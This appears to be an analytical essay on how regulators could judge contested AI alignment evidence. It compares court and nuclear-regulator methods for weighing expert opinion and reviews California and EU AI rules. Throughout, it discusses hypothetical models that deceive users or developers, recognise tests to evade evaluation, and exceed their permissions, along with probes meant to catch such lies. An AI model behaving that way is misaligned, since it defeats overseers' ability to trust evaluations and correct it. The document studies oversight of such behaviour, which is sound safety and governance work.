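Suppose the developer with the $10 billion budget also made the submission about honesty, and a reviewer applies all the criteria to it. The additional findings are hypothetical too.

| Criterion | What the reviewer finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 35% on safety if all preference training counts, 21% under the Frascati tests | The developer hasn't neglected safety |
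| Precise claim | "Will not deceive its users" has no rate, and the benchmark contains 60 failures | The developer changes it to "deceives users in fewer than 2% of conversations" |
| Advance prediction | A dated note predicted that the probe would catch 90% of the model organism's lies | The result of 95% met the prediction |
| Reproducibility | A rerun of the benchmark gives 61 failures | The original score stands |
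| Negative results | The developer built six probes and reported only the best | The 95% may be partly luck |
| Held-out test | The probe catches 62% of the lies told by another team's model organism | The probe works less well on other kinds of lie |
| Failure condition | The developer had promised to stop relying on the probe below 80% | The probe no longer counts as evidence |
| Published evidence | 400 of the 4,000 questions concern the model's own actions, and 41 of the 60 failures are among them | The model fails 10% of those questions and 0.5% of the rest |
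| Safety case | The argument assumes that the model couldn't recognise tests, but an engineer recorded a doubt about this | The reviewer asks for a test that doesn't depend on the assumption |

The reviewer now has good reason to reject the submission, at least for uses in which the model acts on its own and reports what it did. The model failed on 10% of questions about its own actions, well above the 2% the developer claims, but this was not visible in the overall score of 98.5%. Someone from any camp could reach the same conclusion from the developer's own data.

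The developer could respond by training the model until it fails only 1% of those questions, building a probe that also works on the other team's organism, and rerunning the tests after weakening the model's ability to recognise them. If all the results were good, the submission would pass every criterion.

It could still be wrong, because a scheming model that kept some other way of recognising tests would produce the same file. The criteria also wouldn't show whether the new probe would work on the developer's next model. And they could fail a safe model if its developer had kept poor records or made a careless claim. A regulator may accept that last error more readily, since the developer can correct its paperwork and apply again.

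### Rigorous but irrelevant

A researcher could meet every standard of conduct and still study something irrelevant to safety, such as how a model adds two numbers. If reviewers rewarded rigour alone, developers would have a reason to submit work like this, because narrow questions are easier to answer rigorously.

*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses the social sciences' distinction between reliability and validity. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it reflects the thing people want to measure. A bathroom scale that gives consistent weights is reliable, but it isn't a valid measure of height. Most of the conduct criteria concern reliability, while the objection is about validity.

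A safety case deals with the obvious examples because the developer has to say which claim each result supports and why. The study of addition wouldn't support any claim in an argument about deception. A reviewer can also ask how the developer's confidence would have changed if the result had come out the other way. If it wouldn't have changed, the result isn't evidence for the claim, however careful the work was.

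Under this test, relevance depends on the developer's claim rather than on a general theory of which alignment research matters, but some of the camps' disagreement remains. If a reviewer thinks a model is equally likely to be honest or deceptive, and it passes an evaluation that every honest model would pass, the result's value depends on how often deceptive models would pass too. If they would pass 10% of the time, the chance that the model is honest rises from 50% to 91%. If they would pass 90% of the time, it rises to only 53%. If they would always pass, it stays at 50% and the evaluation is irrelevant.

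Garriga-Alonso might choose a figure near 10%, while someone who expects scheming models to recognise any test might choose 100%. A safety case can require the developer to state and justify its figure, and experiments with model organisms can rule out some figures. For a much more capable model, the remaining range could still be wide enough to change the decision.

Work that supports no claim about a current model fails this relevance test. Agent foundations research may take decades to produce useful results, if it ever does, and no developer needs it to show that its next release is safe. If safety cases were the only requirement, companies would have little reason to fund it. A spending requirement could cover it, and a regulator could count the money under the Frascati tests without endorsing the theory behind the research.

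## How courts and nuclear regulators judge contested expertise

Judges and nuclear regulators often have to decide while experts still disagree. We can compare their methods by applying them to the developer with the honesty submission. It has now corrected the faults the reviewer found, and its new probe also catches the lies of other teams' model organisms. It asks permission to rely on this probe for its next, much more capable model. Researchers who share Garriga-Alonso's outlook expect the probe to keep working, while those who share Soares's expect it to fail when it matters most.

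### From general acceptance to a list of factors

An American judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's evidence. For most of the twentieth century, judges mainly asked whether the expert's field accepted the method. This test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder appeal involving a blood pressure "deception test", a crude precursor of the polygraph. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that a scientific principle must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Physiologists and psychologists had not generally accepted the deception test, so the court upheld its exclusion.

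The probe would probably fail this test too, because a large part of the field doubts that it will work on the next model. But a judge could reach the opposite result by defining the field more narrowly, because specialists in lie-detecting probes may trust them more than other alignment researchers do. The test would also exclude Soares, whose theory of a sharp left turn is not generally accepted either. If neither side's experts may testify, the side with the burden of proof would lose, whether that is a developer that must prove its model safe or a regulator that must prove it dangerous.

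In the case that ended the *Frye* test in federal courts, two children had serious birth defects, and their parents blamed Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug their mothers had taken. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients, none of which found that the drug caused malformations. The families had eight well-qualified experts, who relied on animal and test-tube studies, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of the published data. The lower courts excluded this evidence, partly because nobody had published or peer-reviewed the new analysis. The families had to prove that the drug caused the defects, so they lost without a trial.

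In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which do not mention general acceptance, had replaced the *Frye* test, which required it. The majority told judges to check that expert evidence is relevant and reliable, and listed factors to consider, including general acceptance, none of which is decisive.

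| Factor | The probe on the current model | The probe on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method? | Yes, on several model organisms | No, because the model doesn't exist yet |
| Have other scientists reviewed it? | They can review the method and the results | They can review only the argument that it will still work |
| What is its error rate? | Known for lies that researchers trained in | Unknown |
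| Do standards govern its use? | The developer can write them and follow them | The same standards may not suit the new model |
| Do experts accept it? | Most may accept it for a limited claim | One camp does and another doesn't |

The list is more useful than *Frye* because it separates these two uses of the probe. Evidence can be valid for one use and not for another, which the Supreme Court treated as a question of "fit". In the Court's example, evidence about the phases of the moon can help a jury decide whether a night was dark, but it needs further support to help them decide whether someone was likely to behave irrationally that night.

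Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for himself and Justice Stevens, objected that the majority was asking judges to become "amateur scientists". He said he didn't know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its "falsifiability". A regulator could avoid much of this problem by hiring scientists.

A regulator would have more trouble weighing expert testimony than choosing which experts to hear. Under *Daubert*, a judge decides which experts a jury hears, then relies on cross-examination and opposing evidence to expose the weak ones. A regulator has no jury, so after hearing both camps it has to decide for itself whether to approve the probe.

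The *Daubert* majority also accepted that judges would sometimes keep out a genuine insight, because a court has to reach a quick and final judgment about past events, and conjectures that are probably wrong don't help it do so. But a regulator decides about the future. A warning with a 10% chance of being right wouldn't win a civil case, yet it could be a good reason not to release a model that might do irreversible harm. A regulator that copied *Daubert* too closely would discard Soares's warning because nobody can test it safely. To be consistent, it would also have to discard the claim that the probe will work on systems beyond human ability.

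### A responsible body of professionals

English negligence law doesn't require judges to choose between experts who disagree. *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) gave the rule its name, although *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a comment in a Singapore law journal, traces it through more than a century of earlier cases. Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent for following "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if another body of doctors would have done something else.

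Critics thought this left too much to the defendant's medical witnesses. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, addressed the criticism in a case about Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old in hospital with breathing difficulties. According to e-lawresources' *Bolitho v City & Hackney Health Authority*, a doctor didn't come when called because her pager had a flat battery, and the child died. His mother argued that the doctor should have come and put a tube into his airway, and that this would have saved him. The doctor said she wouldn't have inserted a tube even if she had come, and another doctor testified that they wouldn't have either.

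In 1997 Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a judge may reject professional opinion when nobody can show that it is "reasonable or responsible", as isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* quotes him. The opinion must have a logical basis, and the experts must have weighed the risks and benefits. He expected the support of distinguished experts to be enough in the vast majority of cases. Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence* notes that he found the defence's opinion in this case logical and that the other four judges agreed, so the family lost.

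Under this rule, the developer would need to find one responsible body of researchers who would rely on the probe. It wouldn't have to refute Soares or show that most of the field agreed with it. The reviewer could still reject the supporters' opinion as illogical if, for example, they had ignored a test in which the probe missed 38% of another team's planted lies. But Garriga-Alonso and Soares both argue logically from different assumptions, so testing their logic wouldn't settle the dispute, and the developer would win because its side only has to be reasonable.

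That makes *Bolam* the easiest of these methods to apply in a divided field, and also the most lenient, because a bad method is more likely to find a camp that approves it when there are more camps. If a field has ten camps and each independently has a 20% chance of approving a bad method, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Many of the researchers who might vouch for the probe also work for this developer or for competitors that want to use similar methods.

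Negligence law can be somewhat lenient because courts apply it after an injury, to decide whether a doctor should pay compensation. If a responsible body of doctors is wrong, some patients suffer, but the profession can notice the error and change its practice. A regulator that allows a dangerous model may not be able to correct the mistake.

### Separating advocates from evaluators

Nuclear regulators have to decide in advance. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), US regulations require anyone siting a nuclear plant to address the uncertainty in estimates of the earthquakes it might face. In the 1980s, two large studies estimated this hazard for the eastern United States. Their mean estimates differed significantly for most sites, but their medians were much closer. The NRC, the Department of Energy and an industry research institute asked a committee of seven, the Senior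 Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, to work out how to do such studies better. Its method is known as SSHAC.

Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, concluded that hazard studies differed mainly because of how they gathered and combined expert opinion, and less because of the seismology. They advised analysts to represent the range of views that the informed technical community could support, and how much credibility each deserves. They also advised against expecting consensus or treating any one interpretation of a complex question as the correct one.

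The main safeguard is separating the people who argue for a model from those who judge it. Under the NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, a "proponent expert" advocates a particular model and has to defend it against technical challenge. A "resource expert" presents data without advocating anything. A team of evaluators questions both, then builds its own combined model. An independent panel follows the work throughout and checks whether the team has considered all the relevant views and justified its choices, though panel members don't have to agree with those choices.

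In a full study, the evaluators hold three workshops. At the first, they identify the important issues and available data. At the second, they hear proponents of rival models debate, and at the third, the panel challenges their draft. An evaluator who has published a model may argue for it, as long as everyone knows about the change of role and the evaluator then returns to being impartial. Some have ended up proposing that the study not use their own model. If an evaluator keeps taking sides, the team's leader has to remove them.

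The guidelines are also meant to keep evaluators from steering towards an expected answer. Early calculations can show how results change relative to a baseline without revealing the actual hazard. Evaluators of an AI model could similarly work without knowing how much risk the regulator would accept.

Garriga-Alonso and Soares would both be proponents in a study of the probe. Each would have to state his assumptions, explain what evidence would count against his view, and answer the other. The evaluators would then give a best estimate of the chance that the probe fails, the upper and lower limits, and the distribution between them. The NRC calls this the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations".

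SSHAC partly answers step 4 of the argument against substantive review, which holds that criteria must either be empty or belong to one camp. Its rules on roles, challenge and written justification are specific enough for a study to fail them, and they aren't tied to any school of seismology. Regulators have relied widely on the process. After the Fukushima disaster, US plant operators used it to re-evaluate the earthquake hazard at their sites.

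Good procedure doesn't guarantee a good estimate. The NRC says there is no quantitative test of whether a study has captured the full range of defensible views, and that nobody would need the process if there were one. Confidence in the result comes from how the team worked and from the panel's endorsement, but the regulator can still reject it.

An AI regulator would also struggle to find suitable evaluators. They need to understand the technical work, set aside their own position and come from more than one organisation, but many alignment experts work for a developer or have already taken a side in the dispute.

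The process is also expensive. A National Academies panel expected only major critical facilities to use the full version. AI developers could probably afford it, but three workshops and the work between them would be hard to fit into the two months between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

### What the weights decide

In a hypothetical study, three camps estimate the chance that the next model will deceive its developer and cause serious harm without the probe catching it. Optimists say 0.1%, a middle camp says 5% and pessimists say 40%. The evaluators give their estimates weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted mean risk is therefore 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.55%.

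A second team hears the same debate but finds the pessimists less convincing, and chooses weights of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, which give a mean of about 3.8%. If the regulator's limit is 5%, it would block the model based on the first team's study and allow it based on the second's, although the teams agree on every fact about the probe and on what each camp believes.

| Weights (optimists, middle, pessimists) | Mean risk | Share of the mean that comes from the pessimists |
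|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 15.0% | 89% |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 9.55% | 84% |
| 0.6, 0.35, 0.05 | 3.8% | 52% |
| 0.63, 0.37, 0 | 1.9% | 0% |

Nearly all the disagreement is about how much weight to give the pessimists. If the other two camps keep roughly the same weights relative to each other, the mean crosses 5% when the pessimists' weight reaches about 8%. The evaluators have turned a dispute over whether the probe would work into one over whether Soares's view deserves more or less than 8% of the weight, and they can't settle that using the probe's results on current models.

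Equal weights are not neutral. The sponsors of Budnitz and colleagues' report warned that rigid equal weighting can let a single outlier determine the final hazard. The result also depends on how somebody has divided the field into camps. If the optimists split into two camps that both say 0.1%, the equally weighted mean falls from 15% to 11.3%, even though nobody has changed their estimate.

Using the median would reduce the effect of outliers, but this is a drawback in a safety decision. With equal weights, the median is 5%, and it would still be 5% if the pessimists raised their estimate from 40% to 90%, so the regulator would be ignoring how high the pessimists think the risk is.

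The second team's weight of 0.05 might also break the rules. The NRC tells evaluators to leave out views they consider indefensible rather than include them at a low weight to look inclusive. If the team included the pessimists only as a courtesy, it should have given them no weight, and the mean would be 1.9%. If it thought their view was defensible but unlikely, it would have to explain in writing why 0.05 was right. Budnitz and colleagues let evaluators weigh the arguments without rigid weights when experts find fixed numbers artificial, but the regulator would still need to know whether the risk was above its limit.

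The calculation is still useful because it shows when the weights matter. The model would fail in every row of the table with a limit of 1% and pass in every row with a limit of 20%. With a limit of 5%, the regulator at least knows which judgement its decision depends on and can publish its reasons for that judgement.

### Patients, earthquakes and systems nobody has built

Courts and nuclear regulators can check at least some expert opinions against past outcomes. The manufacturer's expert in *Daubert* could cite results from 130,000 patients. Doctors who defend a colleague's decision have usually treated similar patients and seen how they fared. When seismologists updated a set of models of ground shaking in central and eastern North America, they weighted each model partly by how well it matched recorded earthquakes.

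Budnitz and colleagues noted that big earthquakes are so rare along much of the US eastern seaboard that scientists don't understand their sources or mechanisms well. SSHAC was designed for this sort of uncertainty, so thin evidence alone is no reason to reject it for AI. But seismologists still have data from small earthquakes there and large ones elsewhere. An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem seismologists don't face when they study faults.

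There is no record for AI systems beyond human ability, but evaluators could use the record of current models to adjust the weights. They would ask each camp for predictions and give more weight to the camps that predicted well. Before the next model is tested, the optimists might put the chance that it exceeds its permissions at 10%, the middle camp at 30% and the pessimists at 60%. If the model does exceed them, the evaluators multiply each camp's weight by the probability it gave, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. The first team's weights change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.19, 0.35 and 0.46, and the mean risk rises from 9.55% to about 20%.

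This works only if the camps make different predictions about current models. Soares thinks a system may behave well until it becomes generally capable, so pessimists who share his view might, like the optimists, have put the chance of failure at 10%. The same failure would then change the weights to about 0.31 for the optimists, 0.56 for the middle camp and 0.13 for the pessimists. The estimated risk would fall to 7.8% after the model misbehaved, because the middle camp had given the failure the highest probability and would gain weight from both other camps. The optimists would still have two and a half times the pessimists' weight, and a test could not change that ratio if both camps made the same prediction about it.

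## Whether review would favour one camp

When evaluators weight the camps' estimates, anyone can read the weights. A camp's assumptions can also enter a review less visibly, through four choices that a regulator makes before the evaluators start: which risks are in scope, who reviews, what evidence counts, and who bears the burden of proof. Reviewers could be fair to both Garriga-Alonso and Soares and still favour one of them because of these choices.

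The rules for reviewing the developer's plan to rely on its probe for the next model could favour one camp. A rule limited to catastrophic deception would give reviewers no reason to ask whether the model flatters lonely users. If reviewers must have experience of building probes, the panel will include few people who think probes are a distraction. If only test results count as evidence, Soares can't make his case, because he predicts a failure that tests on current models can't show.

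The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the regulator's limit is a 5% risk, and the reviewers agree only that the risk is between 2% and 33%. If the developer has to show that the risk is below 5%, it will fail, and the model won't be released. If the regulator has to show that the risk is above 5%, it will fail, and the model will be released. The first rule favours pessimists and the second favours optimists. No third option is neutral, because the model must be either released or withheld even when neither side can prove its case.

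### A journal that wrote its choices down

Regulators rarely explain such choices in terms of research camps. The editors of the Alignment Journal, which began inviting papers in 2026, have explained theirs that way in some detail.

Eight senior editors make the journal's scholarly decisions, and seven senior researchers advise them. The editors include Vanessa Kosoy, who looks for provable guarantees that agents are safe; Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who studies how networks learn; Andrew Saxe, who works on the theory of deep learning; and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose group at MIT studies how to align AI systems with their users and with society. Tim Rudner and Benjamin Van Roy are experts in probabilistic machine learning and reinforcement learning. Most of them do a good deal of theory, and the journal's criteria also lean towards theory. A submission should make a claim whose significance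 "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem or a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong. The journal welcomes experiments that test such a claim.

An accepted paper must be correct, insightful and valuable. Correctness requires sound proofs, rigorous methods and prominent caveats. Insight means advancing a principled understanding of intelligent systems, and a better benchmark score generally doesn't count. A paper is valuable if, for at least some alignment researchers, nothing else would be more useful to read at the moment.

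The editors decline work that fails these criteria without sending it to reviewers. They give these common cases:

- interpretability results that report what researchers found in a model, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
- evaluations of what models can do or tend to do, without a theoretical or conceptual advance
- papers that present a benchmark or dataset
- "unprincipled training techniques evaluated primarily by performance"
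- attacks and defences that don't engage with theory
- essays about research agendas that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- surveys without deep synthesis

The value criterion accommodates disagreement in the field, because a paper needs only some researchers who would put it first, much as a doctor under *Bolam* needs the support of only one responsible body of colleagues. The insight criterion accommodates far less, because it assumes an answer to the dispute over what counts as progress.

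In *An alignment journal coming soon*, the two managing editors, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), explain that they wanted to start with foundational work because machine-learning conferences serve it badly, partly because such work may not improve a score on any accepted benchmark. They were correcting one bias by adopting the opposite one, which is sensible for a single journal when researchers can publish elsewhere.

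Their discussion with readers also shows how the choice of reviewers can determine a journal's scope. One reader argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical, and asked whether the journal would take very speculative philosophy. They replied that a journal can review a field well only if it has a good editor in that field, and that a new technical journal takes a risk by publishing work judged by less objective criteria. The scope announced later includes moral philosophy, but a highly speculative essay would still struggle to meet the requirement for precision, so it could be excluded even if nobody had judged it worthless.

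### An experiment and a proof

The August 2026 study in which AI agents reduced ten alignment failures would probably not reach a reviewer at this journal in its published form. Its main results are training methods judged by benchmark scores, and such work is very close to the fourth item on the list. The editors welcome rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier systems, but the agents mostly trained small open models.

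Chen and colleagues could write another paper from the same data, such as a general account of when methods tuned to one benchmark fail on others. That account would not depend on any particular benchmark, and the editors say they would like more negative results. But the paper would be about measurement, and the methods that reduced the failures would become supporting material.

A benchmark-based rule would disadvantage theory just as much. Suppose a regulator counts safety research only if it improves a model's score on an approved benchmark by at least 10 points. The mathematician's proof that suitable training data prevent sycophancy involves no model or score, so it would not count. If a developer then uses the theorem to select its training data and its model's sycophancy score improves by 30 points, the regulator would credit the developer's experiment. A proof that a popular method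 can never work would fare even worse, because its practical use is to stop people from using the method.

Each gatekeeper could accept that the other's favourite paper is correct and still disagree about its importance. This does limited harm at a journal, because an author it turns away can publish elsewhere, and developers can use the method whether or not the editors liked it. MacKinlay and Riedel also wrote that a journal shouldn't be too certain of its ability to judge a paper's long-term effect on the world. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model has to judge long-term effects, and a developer it turns away can't ask a different government for permission to sell the model in the same market.

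### What current rules ask reviewers to judge

Two laws and one voluntary code already in place, along with a law on auditors, show how far regulators have gone towards such judgements.

| Rule | Operative words | Kind of review | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework | Procedural | Law since September 2025 |
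| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | "a detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable | Substantive | Final version published in July 2025; voluntary |
| California's SB 813 | "assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model" | Substantive, by standards still to come | Enacted in 2026; the state has until January 2028 to act |
| California's AB 1405 | a signed statement that the auditor followed the law's provisions | Procedural | Enacted in 2026; auditor registry due by January 2029 |

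On 29 September 2025, California's governor approved SB 53, which applies to large developers of the most advanced models (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). A developer's framework describes how it approaches certain safety matters, according to the legislative digest in *AB 1405* (2026) from CalMatters, a Californian news organisation that tracks bills. An official can check that the framework exists and that the company does what it promised. The state's attorney general can enforce a civil penalty for noncompliance (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

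SB 53 lets a developer describe any approach it likes, but it must also describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". This could favour iterative alignment. When most companies rely on that approach, it will be the consensus, and a company can satisfy this part of the law by doing what its competitors do.

The EU's Code goes much further. It offers developers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission says that its safety chapter is relevant only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". The *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in full by the Future of Life Institute, says that before releasing a model, a developer must analyse its risks, decide whether they are acceptable, allow a margin for error and explain the decision in a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under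 which its justification would no longer hold.

The Code's standard for evidence is also substantive. Evaluations must have internal validity (the result is accurate in the test setting), external validity and reproducibility. External validity means people can use the results "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". To judge this, a reviewer has to infer real behaviour from the proxy, an inference that Bowkis and colleagues consider fuzzy at best. The developer must also send at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can look at some of the raw material itself.

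The Code doesn't tie developers to one agenda. Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming and model organisms, and its examples of safety measures include quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour. The mathematician's theorem could therefore support a safety measure, but it couldn't replace the evaluations, because the developer must still test whether its safety measures work, including when someone tries to defeat them.

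A camp's assumptions can enter a review through the definitions. "Best practice" means the methods that providers themselves accept as best, so the companies decide what qualifies. "State of the art", which the Code requires in many places, means the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice. A reviewer applying that standard must say which research is at the forefront, and the survey of agendas by O'Brien and colleagues shows how differently experts might answer.

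The developer has to justify its decision, but it also chooses the criteria for acceptable risk and applies them. It must give the AI Office its report by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report first. The Office could therefore still be reading the justification while the public is using the model, and any harm from a slow review would fall on people other than the developer.

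SB 813 leaves more undecided. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will select and regulate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls this a first-in-the-nation framework for third-party assessments. The agency must consult working groups about standards. But if skill at choosing metrics helps an organisation win designation, the choice of reviewer will largely decide what evidence counts. For example, if the agency designates only organisations that specialise in dangerous-capability tests, the reviews will be based on those tests.

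The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, describes two levels of standard in an earlier version of the bill. The minimum standard would have concerned compliance with state law, while the advanced one would have covered whether a company's measures against foreseeable risks were adequate and whether the remaining risk was appropriate. The digest of the enacted law mentions neither level. Lawmakers have postponed deciding what a good assessment contains, and whoever joins the working groups will have the first chance to decide.

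### A small circle

Critics of substantive review worry that the reviewers will come from a small group with ties to the developers. The Alignment Journal is some evidence for this. One of its advisers, Jacob Tsimerman, works on OpenAI's safety team, and two others, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, used to work at OpenAI. Van Roy, a senior editor, leads a team at Google DeepMind. A reader of the journal's first announcement thought it assumed some of the worldviews of the community around LessWrong, and other academics might feel it was not addressed to them.

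Governments also recruit people who have worked at the leading AI companies. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter wanted the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They urged the AI Office to copy the UK's AI Security Institute, which had hired technical experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The EU unit would probably have to hire from such companies too if it wanted many people who have worked on the most advanced models, since few organisations build them.

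The Code addresses this with a strict definition of independence. An external evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions. The drafters had discussed dropping external evaluation, but *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that they kept it mandatory. A developer can go without external evaluation if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days, though it must then allow for the added uncertainty. It can also go without if the new model is similar to one already judged safe, which depends partly on the new model scoring no higher on capability benchmarks.

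California's lawmakers weakened the conflict-of-interest rules in AB 1405. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted version, according to its digest, bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. It also bars audits by anyone with an interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, which might cover a recent employee. But an auditor who hopes to work for the company later still has a reason to be lenient, even if they don't apply until the audit is over.

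These rules all concern money and employment, which are poor guides to which camp a researcher belongs to. Leike and Hubinger work for the same company but disagree about how hard the problem will become. Garriga-Alonso left his safety job and is more optimistic than either. An evaluator with no financial tie to any developer may still believe that good test results are nearly all the evidence anyone needs. The Code favours such people by requiring external evaluators to have experience of running evaluations, which someone who considers evaluations a distraction is unlikely to have. Stricter rules on conflicts of interest would make reviewers less lenient towards their friends but would do little to change which theories they believe.

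The Alignment Journal also tentatively plans to widen its pool of reviewers by paying them roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper and announcing submissions publicly so that any researcher can volunteer. Editors would usually invite no more than one reviewer suggested by the author. Payment could attract specialists from neighbouring fields who have no other reason to help. But with open volunteering, the people most eager to review a paper on interpretability may be those who already think interpretability matters.

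### Who gains from the rules

Another objection is that companies will support rules they find easy to meet. The California committee quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, who argued in June 2026 that a qualified third party should test powerful models for four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the others. He wanted authorities to block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards.

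Anthropic already gives METR unredacted risk reports, so a duty to do so would change little for it, but a rival might have to build the whole process from scratch. An outside review that cost $5 million in fees and staff time would take 0.05% of a $10 billion research budget and 5% of a $100 million one. The Code reduces some duties for small and medium-sized companies for this kind of reason. OpenAI's proposal to set common benchmarks partly by perplexity raises a similar concern.

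A company's interest in a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad. A restaurant with a clean kitchen gains from hygiene inspections, and so do its customers. Companies also don't all gain from the same thing. Tech trade associations opposed SB 813, and their members would have kept more freedom without it. It helps to check whether people who gain nothing from a requirement would also choose it. Independent researchers such as Cotra also want outside investigators to see and publish more of the evidence, which makes the case for access much stronger than Anthropic's support alone would. Perplexity has no comparable support in the evidence so far.

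From January 2029, only registered firms may sell audits covered by AB 1405 in California. These firms will have a protected market, and they will also have a reason to favour audits that are frequent and easy to standardise. Checking whether a company followed its own framework is easier to standardise and repeat than judging whether a safety argument works.

A reader asked what the Alignment Journal would do if AI companies offered support to make capability evaluations more prestigious. The answer was that the risk of bias outweighed the benefit, although donations from individual employees might be acceptable. The journal's first year of funding comes instead from a pooled fund for AI safety, but MacKinlay and Riedel accept that philanthropic funders will influence how it develops too.

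### Harms that are already here

A separate criticism of the scope is that alignment experts will write rules about disasters and neglect the people AI systems harm today. The EU Code requires every developer it covers to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Amodei's list is similar, and neither list includes discrimination or privacy. The Alignment Journal says it is currently unlikely to review papers on the societal impacts, ethics and governance of AI.

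The Code also requires developers to consider other possible risks, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health and sexual images made without consent. But a risk qualifies as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. Suppose a company's new model ranks women's job applications below men's, and a weaker model from three years ago did the same. The company could argue that the harm isn't specific to advanced capabilities and leave it out of its report.

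Supporters of a narrow scope can reply that other laws deal with discrimination, and the Code does describe itself as one part of a larger body of EU law. This is a fair answer when another authority actually handles discrimination, just as a fire inspector can ignore the food in a restaurant if a food inspector also visits. The answer is much weaker if governments assign their limited technical staff to catastrophic risk and leave the other authority unable to examine a model. A regulator could check this by asking, for each harm it excludes, who else has both the legal power and the access to investigate it.

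The Code covers loss of control, so Garriga-Alonso and Soares both have a subject to debate in a review, while a researcher who studies biased hiring may be left out. A panel that balanced the alignment camps perfectly could still neglect present harms.

### Whether safeguards limit capture

The most common defence of imperfect review is that without it, the developer's own view prevails. If no outsider reviews the decision whether to release a model, the developer alone decides which risks to consider, whom to ask, which results to believe and how much doubt to tolerate. The fair comparison is therefore between a regulator with one camp's assumptions and a company with its own assumptions and a financial interest in releasing the model.

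That is a strong argument against leaving developers alone, but it doesn't justify every kind of review. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an early version of the Californian bill would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified. Another version would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. If the certifier belonged to a camp that turned out to be wrong, its mistake would have left victims worse off than if there had been no review. The digest of the enacted law contains neither provision. A mistaken review that only adds information does less harm, because people can ignore it.

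Mixed panels are a second safeguard, but their value depends on who sits on them. The July version of SB 813 would have created a commission of seven: two business representatives, an academic who researches AI safety, one person each for civil society and workers, and the state's attorney general and the president of its accountancy board (or their delegates). This is a good mixture of interests, but only one seat required experience of safety research. In a technical dispute between camps, the other six members might simply have followed the academic's camp.

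Adding experts helps with part of this problem. Suppose 30% of qualified researchers belong to a pessimistic camp and an agency picks experts at random. A single expert has a 30% chance of being a pessimist. A panel of seven has a 92% chance of including at least one pessimist, but only a 13% chance of having a pessimistic majority. Somebody on the panel will therefore probably raise the minority's objection, but the objection will probably not win a vote. If the panel publishes only its verdict, the public can't tell whether its members came from different camps or all from the same one.

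Readers can see the difference when dissents are published. Anthropic's June proposal would require an outside evaluator to publish a review covering the adequacy and rigour of the developer's risk report, any inappropriate redactions, and whether the evaluator disagrees with the report's main claims. The EU Code lets external evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, subject to confidentiality. If they study a model after its release, developers in most cases can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

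Under the Alignment Journal's plans, dissent can go unpublished. Each accepted paper will carry a reviewer's abstract describing its strengths and weaknesses. If the authors can't accept the wording and nobody finds a compromise, they can withdraw the paper, and the journal publishes nothing. This is reasonable for authors, who can take their work elsewhere. But a developer with the same right could withdraw its safety case whenever a review went badly and try again with a friendlier evaluator. AB 1405 has a related weakness. It requires auditors to give their report to the company they audited, but the law's digest mentions no duty to publish it. Dissents would restrain a captured reviewer only if the regulator also published them for failed and withdrawn submissions.

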